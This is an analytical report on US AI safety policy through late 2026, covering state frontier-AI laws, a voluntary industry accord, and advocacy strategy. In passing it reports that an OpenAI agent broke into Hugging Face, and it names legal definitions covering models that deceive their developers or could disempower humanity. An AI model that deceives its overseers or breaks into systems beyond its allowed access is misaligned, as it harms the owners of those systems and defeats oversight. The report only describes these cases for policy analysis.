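Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

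| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord is the fastest progress so far for supporters of outside audits. Companies have about three months after signing it to hire an auditor, whereas the Illinois audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. The accord's auditors should also check whether a company's controls work, not only whether it follows its own published framework.

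The effect of the audits is much less certain. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company's auditors will report to a committee of its own board. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding firm, and the government would have no legal power under the accord to object. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the agreement as nonbinding, and it remains so even with deadlines.

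The accord could help or hinder a later law. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A legislator who wants compulsory audits can quote that line to the companies that signed the accord. But opponents can cite the accord as proof that no law is necessary.

### Speed against durability

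A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order quickly and without Congress. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an order that used a wartime production law to make developers tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Parts of Biden's policy outlived the order, though the reporting duty did not. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute alongside the order, and the Trump administration kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By mid-2026 the office had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the order's computing threshold also inspired the ones in several state bills. This pattern fits what DellaVigna and colleagues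 found in American cities, where a measure was more likely to last if it belonged to an existing routine.

Executive action can also end within a single presidency. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how informal negotiations were enough to lift the June export controls on Anthropic's models. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. But the controls stopped the use of a model within days, which no legislature could have done without giving someone the power in advance.

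Laws can also be weakened, as the EU's delay shows. But the act's opponents needed a formal proposal and the agreement of two more institutions, which took about six months. Supporters had time to argue, and most of the act survived.

An international agreement would cover more developers than any national law, but more governments would have to agree to it. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Its proposed terms are human control of AI, prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so he could weaken or block the compact.

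The table compares the main venues. The times are rough, and assume that whoever controls the agenda has already decided to act.

| Venue | Who must agree | Typical time | Binding force | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president | Weeks to months | Binds agencies, but companies only through existing law | Very easy: the next president can revoke it in a day |
| Voluntary accord | The government and each company | Weeks to months | None in law | Very easy: a company can stop complying |
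| US Congress | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators, and the president | Months to years | High | Hard: needs another law |
| US state | The legislature and governor | Months to two years | High, unless federal law overrides it | Moderate: needs another state law |
| British government bill | The cabinet, then Parliament | About a year | High | Moderate: a new majority can repeal it |
| EU law | The Commission, the Parliament and most national governments | Two to four years, then a phase-in | High in 27 countries | Hard: the Commission must propose the change |
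| Chinese agency rules | The agencies, with their leaders' approval | Months | High | Easy, if the leaders want it |
| G20 agreement | All members, including the US and China | A year or more | Political only | Easy: a government can ignore it |

Counting only the formal steps is most misleading for Britain, because it makes the process look much quicker than it has been. A government bill can pass in about a year, but supporters of the AI bill have already waited more than two years for the government to introduce one.

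Supporters can also use a fast venue to prepare for a slower one. If the six companies hire auditors by the end of 2026, they will have a year's experience of audits before the Illinois duty starts. Legislators elsewhere could then see what audits cost and whether they find anything. But early practice could set a low standard. If the first auditors do only superficial checks, companies will be able to recommend those cheap audits when a legislature starts drafting, and supporters will have to argue for stricter audits than people are used to.

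## A worked case: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all derive from SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It passed both chambers of the state's legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a much weaker successor, SB 53. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The later bills reused parts of the earlier ones, so readers can trace which duties survived and where the others were dropped.

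### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, all before training began.

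Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Companies that rent out computing power also had to check whether large customers planned to train a covered model.

An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a newly trained model, the maximum penalty would therefore have been at least $10 million.

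Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee defended the bill as undemanding because the risk assessments matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

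The legislature softened the bill before passing it. In June the bill required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but by August it only required the developer to take "reasonable care". The legislature also dropped a state division that would have accredited auditors. The Senate had backed an early version 32–1, and the Assembly passed the final one 49–15.

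Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave several reasons for refusing to sign:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The public could get a false sense of security.
- It ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to basic functions as well as risky ones.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

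He also rejected two arguments opponents had used. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. The veto ended the bill but left Wiener with a description of what the governor might accept.

### How the expert report changed the argument

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the working group. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 that summer, so opponents could not easily dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

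The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but it broadened what could meet Newsom's demand for evidence, arguing that evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as well as harm that has already happened. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

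The group also pointed out that developers hold most of the information about their models' risks. It compared this to the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on its products. If officials lack evidence because companies have not disclosed it, that lack is a reason to require disclosure, whereas SB 1047's opponents had treated it as a reason to wait.

In its eight principles, the group therefore favoured published safety information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system, but did not call for shutdown powers or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

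The group could also cite new evidence. Since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test in their field, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The report probably helped for political reasons too. Cairney and Zahariadis propose that officials are more receptive to proposals they regard as their own, and these principles came from experts the governor had chosen. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of the arguments, because a bill that followed the report was also much weaker.

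### SB 53: what the legislature added and removed

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025, before the report came out, and said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. At first the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0, but the vote is weak evidence of support for safety duties because they were not yet in the text.

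In July, after the report came out, Wiener amended the bill to require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's office described these requirements as turning companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits from 2030, citing both the working group and New York's RAISE Act, which that state's legislature had just passed (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

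The committee knew the main practical objection, that there were too few qualified auditors. It answered that a legal requirement would create demand for them, and that starting in 2030 would give the market four years to grow. It also compared self-assessment by developers to letting students mark their own exams.

Most of these gains disappeared in early September. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". They included:

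- removing the audits
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue at which a company faces the main duties from $100 million to $500 million
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- taking away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, although some organisations may not have had time to revise their positions. The Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", in a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Newsom had vetoed the 2024 bill after receiving it in finished form. His staff helped to shape the 2025 bill, which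 removed most of the risk of another veto.

SB 53 did not address Newsom's first objection. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so it excludes even more of the small developers he had worried about. It is also harder to update, because a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold. SB 53 also does not distinguish between risky and basic uses of a model.

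It did change the burden on companies. A veto message is therefore an incomplete guide to what a governor will sign. If supporters had rewritten SB 1047 to cover small models, the governor might well have vetoed it again.

A less visible cut narrowed the definition of an incident. The July text covered a loss of control that damaged property, but the final version requires death or bodily injury. The final version also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

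OpenAI might therefore not have had to report to California that its agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 probably would have required a report, because it covered critical failures of a developer's controls that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm.

### Five versions compared

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way in December, and the amendments changed much of it.

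The table is based on the bill texts and committee analyses already named, CSIS's comparison of state bills, and Mondaq's account of the signed Illinois act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed | Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m; computing providers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500m revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m, and of some cheaper models | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | As SB 53 |
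| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | **Dropped**; must disclose any outside assessment | Yearly | **Dropped** as a yearly duty | **Returned**: yearly from 2028 |
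| Liability for dangerous models | Release ban; state can sue for damages | **Dropped** | Release ban | **Dropped** | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | **Dropped** | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | Civil penalties, sought by the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors | **Dropped** | Employees and contractors |

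The table's 72-hour reporting deadline for Illinois is more likely to be right than the 15 days CSIS gives, because Mondaq quotes the signed act.

The duty to publish a safety framework is in every version, and it adds little burden for leading developers because they already publish similar documents. Neither the ban on releasing a dangerous model nor the shutdown duty has returned in any of the signed laws. For a few weeks in 2025, SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the September analysis no longer lists that requirement.

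The Illinois law requires audits, but weaker ones than SB 1047 proposed. SB 1047's auditor would have assessed a developer's internal controls and checked whether the developer had met its legal duties, including the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the developer's own framework. This requirement is close to the clause that California removed in September 2025, but it starts two years sooner than that clause would have.

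### Copying between states

Parts of the Illinois act repeat California's wording. Both laws encourage disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". The Illinois reporting deadline starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That phrase was already in SB 1047, which shows that drafters can reuse text from a bill that a governor vetoed. The phrase may have reached Illinois through New York's bill, which also had a 72-hour deadline.

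The ideas also spread through people and groups who worked on more than one measure. The Secure AI Project backed all three laws, according to Transformer. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. CSIS reports that leading state lawmakers coordinated their efforts and that many of the same civil society groups also worked on the EU's code of practice for AI models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then led work on part of that code.

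Copying also spreads weaknesses. Illinois limits reportable losses of control to those that cause death or injury, so its law has the same gap as California's for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The July version of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk to include harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but another of California's September cuts limited the definition to harm from a single incident. That restriction has since reached Congress in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026.

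An existing law can weaken a later bill as well as support it. In New York, SB 53 gave anyone who thought the RAISE Act too strict an alternative that a Democratic governor had already signed. The final act adopted California's revenue threshold and dropped the earlier bill's coverage of some cheaper models. New York's drafters had probably included those models because of DeepSeek's R1, a powerful Chinese model that reportedly cost little to train. No other provision in these bills came as close to addressing Newsom's worry about small models.

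In Illinois the same California text served as a minimum. Supporters could present the transparency duties as settled and spend their effort on audits.

### Why Illinois kept the audits

Legislators had usually supported audits. California's legislature passed audit requirements in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed them in 2025, but they were dropped in negotiations with the governor. In SB 53, amendments meant to satisfy opponents removed them. None of these setbacks came from a legislature voting against audits, so supporters who counted votes would have been looking at the wrong stage of the process.

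Several things differed in Illinois:

| | California, 2024 | Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI opposed the bill | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Existing state laws | None on frontier models | California's and New York's |
| What the auditor checks | Legal safety duties | The developer's own framework |
| Level of concern | Mostly about future models | Mythos had just shown advanced hacking skills |
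| Governor | Vetoed the bill | Said he would sign within days of the final vote |

The text of the Illinois act helps explain OpenAI's change of position. The company had opposed an earlier bill with a release ban, a shutdown duty and large penalties, and the Illinois act has no release ban or shutdown duty. By 2026 OpenAI also had to prepare for the California and New York laws, so the main additional burden of the Illinois act was the audit. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements.

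Trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network still opposed the bill. But two of the largest companies that would have to pay for audits accepted them, which gave Pritzker less reason to worry about driving business away. He may have worried less in any case, because Illinois has much less of the AI industry to protect than California does. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

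No single case can show which difference mattered most. The companies' support is a strong candidate because it removed the objection that had worked in the other two states. But that support depended on the narrower audit and the earlier laws. Advocates who copy the Illinois text in another state cannot assume that developers will endorse it again, especially if the new bill requires a separate audit.

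In 2026, California created a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks when Newsom signed SB 813, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A framework doesn't by itself require developers to be assessed, but it could help produce the qualified assessors whose absence was an argument against audits in 2025.

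### Bills that stalled

The six state bills that CSIS compares only weakly support the idea that moderate bills pass and ambitious ones fail. CSIS draws roughly that conclusion, and the three laws suggest it when viewed alone. By mid-2026, two of the three bills whose final text did not require yearly audits had become law, compared with one of the three that did.

Massachusetts S. 2630 fits the theory poorly. It uses California's thresholds, gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and lets them choose whether to hire outside evaluators. It was still pending in July 2026, although Democrats control the state's legislature and governorship. A moderate text that another state has already adopted is evidently not enough to get a bill passed, at least not quickly.

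Michigan's HB 4668 fits the theory better, since it would require audits and was not close to passing. It would cover developers that spent over $5 million on a single model and $100 million on all their models in a year, which could include companies the other laws miss. But it is not stricter in every respect, because it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Michigan also has a divided legislature, which could explain the delay regardless of the bill's contents.

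The California working group noted in 2025 that Illinois was considering a bill with yearly outside audits. That bill didn't become law, so someone studying Illinois in 2025 would have classed audits as a failed idea. The idea succeeded there a year later, after two other states had acted and two large developers had come to support it.

Only a handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, according to Babwah Brennen, and some of those bills may still pass. So few cases are better evidence of how rare success is than of what causes it. The published comparisons also mostly describe what the texts require and leave out factors such as a sponsor's persistence or a governor's private objections.

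Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections, while New York removed them and kept the framework and incident reports. Connecticut's choice looks natural because the protections place little burden on a state or a company, but negotiators in one state may give up a clause that passes easily in another.

A partial law can still be useful if other states supply the missing parts. Connecticut doesn't make developers publish safety frameworks, but California does, so an employee in Connecticut can compare what the company does with what it has promised. If Congress overrode California's law, Connecticut's protection for employees would be much less useful.

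### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI act shows that signing can be too early to count a bill as a success. The act, which was not a frontier AI law, required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act with a narrower one in May, so the original duties never applied to anyone.

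The breadth of Colorado's act probably explains much of why it fared differently from the frontier laws, because its opponents could find affected employers in every legislator's district. Federal pressure and lawsuits also played a part, so breadth alone may not have been enough to make Colorado retreat.

The two years between the law's signing and its start date gave those opponents time to organise before anyone had seen the law work. The Illinois audit requirement has a similar weakness. It takes effect in January 2028, so its supporters will have to defend it throughout the 2027 legislative session, before any audit has been completed under the act.

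## Deciding where to put effort on AI safety measures

The frontier AI laws show how a few proposals passed, but they are a poor guide to AI safety ideas in general, because anyone choosing cases in 2026 naturally picks proposals that made progress. Tracking every item on a list written before the outcomes were known avoids that problem.

### What happened to twelve ideas from 2023

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Luke Muehlhauser listed measures he thought would reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He worked for the funder Open Philanthropy and was on Anthropic's board. He published the list on 17 April 2023, before any American state had a frontier AI law.

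Each idea below has one code, for the furthest step that any American government had taken by 5 December 2026, even if the measure has since ended. A step counts if it does a substantial part of what Muehlhauser described. Where he combined two demands, such as tracking and licensing, the code follows the more demanding one. From furthest to least far, the codes are:

- *Federal law*: Congress enacted it.
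- *State law*: at least one state enacted it, fully or in part.
- *Executive action*: a president or federal agency issued an order or rule, or funded a programme.
- *Introduced only*: legislators filed a bill, but it has not become law.
- *Never taken up*: none of these happened.

The entry on export controls comes from Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The entries on chips draw on Eastland and Kasanmascheff, and the entry on shutdown draws on WLRN.

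| Idea | Code | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Executive action | The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Introduced only | Congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill |
| 3. Tracking of chips and licences for large clusters | Executive action | Since November 2026, some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies need a licence |
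| 4. Licences to develop frontier models | Introduced only | The MONITOR Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 5. Information security requirements | State law | California makes large developers publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased models |
| 6. Testing, partly by independent auditors | State law | Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028 |
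| 7. Funding for alignment and evaluation research | Executive action | The National Science Foundation awarded grants for safe AI in 2023 |
| 8. Funding for defensive security research | Executive action | The Pentagon's research agency ran a contest to build AI that finds and fixes software flaws |
| 9. Antitrust exemption for safety collaboration | Never taken up | No bill appears to propose one |
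| 10. Incident reporting | State law | California, New York and Illinois |
| 11. Clearer liability for AI harms | State law | California stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own |
| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Introduced only | The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 |

Congress had enacted none of the twelve. Four had become state law at least in part, four had led to executive action, three had only led to a bill, and one had led to none of these.

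The rule is generous, since it counts export controls that lasted only 18 days and the Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to suspend their AI systems, whereas Muehlhauser had in mind a physical power switch for data centres. A stricter rule that counted only measures now in force that do most of what he described would leave incident reporting in California and perhaps the two research items. But the count could also improve within weeks, since chip security would become the first of the twelve measures in federal law if the defence bill passes as agreed.

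Eight successes out of twelve is compatible with only about 5 per cent of bills in Congress becoming law in any form, because the first rate counts ideas and the second counts bills. An idea gets many attempts, in many legislatures, and needs only one partial success to count. If an idea had 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance, it would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

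Adoption also does not show that the list caused anything. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas was original to him and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them, so he may have picked ideas that already had support. The National Science Foundation had announced its grant programme, with money from Open Philanthropy, before he published. The June export controls followed a scare about a particular model's hacking skills, and officials would probably have reacted to that even without the list.

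The options that Muehlhauser deliberately left off his list make a rough comparison group. Some of them advanced, so an idea evidently didn't need to be on the list to do so. He guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research in general, but the government opened a pilot in 2024, and the Great American AI Act would have written it into law. He had mixed feelings about controls on chip exports, which Congress is now close to tightening.

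Prediction markets may already provide a better test. When a copy of Muehlhauser's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Andre Ferretti, opened a market for each idea on whether the United States would adopt it by 2028. Comparing the early prices with the outcomes would show which results surprised informed observers. Chip security might be one of them. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it implied "a complete surveillance society" and expected such ideas to "die stillborn", yet it is now closer to federal law than anything else on the list.

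Expert agreement does not explain the pattern well either. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 practices for AI companies. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits, and weaker versions of all three have reached state law. But most of the 50 practices had majority support, so agreement could hardly predict which ones would reach law. The experts were also judging what companies should do, not what governments should require.

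The rest of the pattern fits what other cases suggest, though twelve ideas are too few to prove it. States passed laws requiring disclosure and reporting, while federal action mostly concerned China, hacking or research funding. Licensing, which costs developers most, has got no further than a bill.

### More research or more advocacy

The antitrust exemption looks like what Jason Green-Lowe calls an orphaned policy, meaning one that researchers have proposed but nobody is presenting to officials who could adopt it. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In a series of posts in 2025, he estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and he listed eleven orphaned policies. He wanted funders to move money and jobs into advocacy. He doubted they would, so he also urged researchers to write policy documents that an official could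 use.

His case rests on the claim that good ideas don't spread by themselves, because politics is noisy and other people are promoting their own. The AI Action Plan supports this, since organisations sent officials 4,784 recommendations. The journalist Ezra Klein told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that experts who wanted influence would have to move to Washington and spend years getting to know people in government. In 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* added that outreach could give technical research more time to succeed, and pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for technical work, had turned to outreach.

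Researchers reasonably reply that a bad law can be worse than none. One reader told Green-Lowe that a few policies probably do most of the good and that some promising ones would do harm, so there should be many more proposals than drafts. Marsh similarly argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Within a year, Muehlhauser went from weakly favouring subsidies for American chipmaking to weakly opposing them.

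A restriction can also help the competitors it was meant to hold back, as a satellite case shows. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, according to a former congressman who voted for the change and now regrets it. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he uses the case to argue against the current chip bills. He also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, though this doesn't prove that export controls caused the growth.

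Green-Lowe accepted part of this. He had no objection to the field proposing five or ten times as many ideas as it turns into draft legislation. But he complained that, as far as he knew, the filter his critic wanted did not exist, because nobody rigorously compares the ideas, chooses a few, writes legislation for them and shows it to policymakers.

Officials can become very worried about a problem and still adopt nothing, as Congress did with Social Security in the 1940s, so somebody has to offer them a remedy. Another reader thought advocates should concentrate on explaining the risks, because far more people agree about those than about the solutions. That would be easier to organise, but it wouldn't give officials anything to adopt.

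The evidence does little to settle the dispute. The three-to-one ratio is Green-Lowe's estimate, and even an accurate ratio wouldn't show what one more researcher or advocate would achieve. He also had an interest in the answer, because his advocacy group relied on donors. The best evidence on advocacy is the Brazilian experiment, in which briefing mayors about tax reminder letters had a modest effect, but such a letter is much easier to adopt than an AI law.

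It is more useful to ask what a particular proposal lacks. No one has drafted or sponsored the antitrust exemption. Location tracking for chips has sponsors, but it is not yet clear whether it works. Nvidia, which once had doubts, announced on 30 November that some overseas customers would have to install software that can locate its chips.

Illinois has a law on outside audits, but the audits need better rules. Bullock notes that developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. The Illinois act does not expressly give any agency the power to write rules against that. Legislators could immediately use research that works out how to license auditors and manage their conflicts of interest.

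Together, the cases modestly favour Green-Lowe's view that the shortage is in the work of turning white papers into bills. That work needs people who can draft legislation and who know the subject well enough to reject a bad idea.

Besides research and advocacy, AI safety needs people to build institutions. Muehlhauser now leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that most of the institutions AI needs don't exist. He wants organisations that investigate incidents and verify companies' safety claims, much as separate bodies do for aviation. According to the summary, many such projects could find funding but lack people willing to build them. A law that requires audits will achieve little without competent auditors, so building these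 organisations could make later proposals more feasible.

### A modest law or a ban

The most ambitious AI bill of 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

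The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill, which generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. During the pause, companies could not train or modify such systems or deploy unreleased ones. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years.

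Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before they introduced it. An early summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Current models already match people on many tasks, so that wording might have banned products on sale. The introduced version covers AI that exceeds people in most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government. This part may be harder to apply, because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before it did it.

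Under the pause, development would stop until the department was ready, whereas most regulation lets companies carry on until an agency acts. A president who disliked regulation could not protect companies by leaving the department unstaffed, because that would prolong the pause. Opponents could fairly reply that a budget dispute might keep the entire industry shut for years.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the article. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump told the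 United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", so he seems almost certain to veto the bill if it passes.

Supporters of a ban argue that modest laws don't deal with the danger they fear. A published safety framework doesn't stop a company from building a system that nobody can control, and an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong. If AI could soon do most AI research itself, audits that begin in 2028 may start too late. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and a consensus that developers can build it safely. Companies would then have to show that their systems are safe, as they do for a new medicine.

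Supporters of modest laws reply that a government can't enforce strong rules without people who understand AI, and that a modest law is how it gets those people. Bullock argues that nobody can build this expertise in days or even months, so it has to exist before an emergency. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose budget is now about $15 million. CSIS found that opinion had also moved towards milder measures, from OpenAI openly advocating licensing in 2023 to an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks by 2026.

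Suppose, for illustration, that a modest law requiring audits has a 20 per cent chance of passing in the next two years and a ban has a 1 per cent chance. If both take the same effort, the ban is the better choice only if it would reduce the risk more than 20 times as much as the law. People who think audits barely affect the risk will find that easy to believe, but those who expect a ban to push development abroad, or think good audits would catch most problems, will doubt it.

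Survival rates for policy proposals can help estimate a measure's odds of adoption, and they clearly favour modest laws. There are no comparable data on how much each measure would reduce risk, because nobody has observed either one working against a superintelligent system. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is and what would contain it, and political science can help only with the odds of adoption.

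### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

The choice would be easier if a radical bill also helped modest ones pass. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the *radical flank effect*. It could help the moderates, because a demand for a ban makes audits look reasonable, or hurt them, because opponents can present everyone in the movement as an extremist.

The classic evidence is Herbert Haines's study of the American civil rights movement from 1957 to 1970, which found that outside donations to moderate groups rose as more radical ones became prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people, who read about animal rights and climate groups. Support for a moderate group was higher when the movement also included a group that used radical tactics, but a group with only radical goals did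 not have this effect.

Sanders and Casar have a radical goal, but they are pursuing it by the ordinary method of filing a bill. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the Ban Act to help supporters of audits. The experiments also measured public sympathy, which affects a committee's decision at most indirectly.

An episode from 2024 shows how the harm might happen. The Center for AI Policy published a model bill that would have required developers to get permits. It would also have let an administrator shut down the frontier AI industry for six months and, if the president declared an emergency, seize hardware. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024) called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and also attacked SB 1047, as if the two belonged together, although SB 1047 had no permits or emergency seizures.

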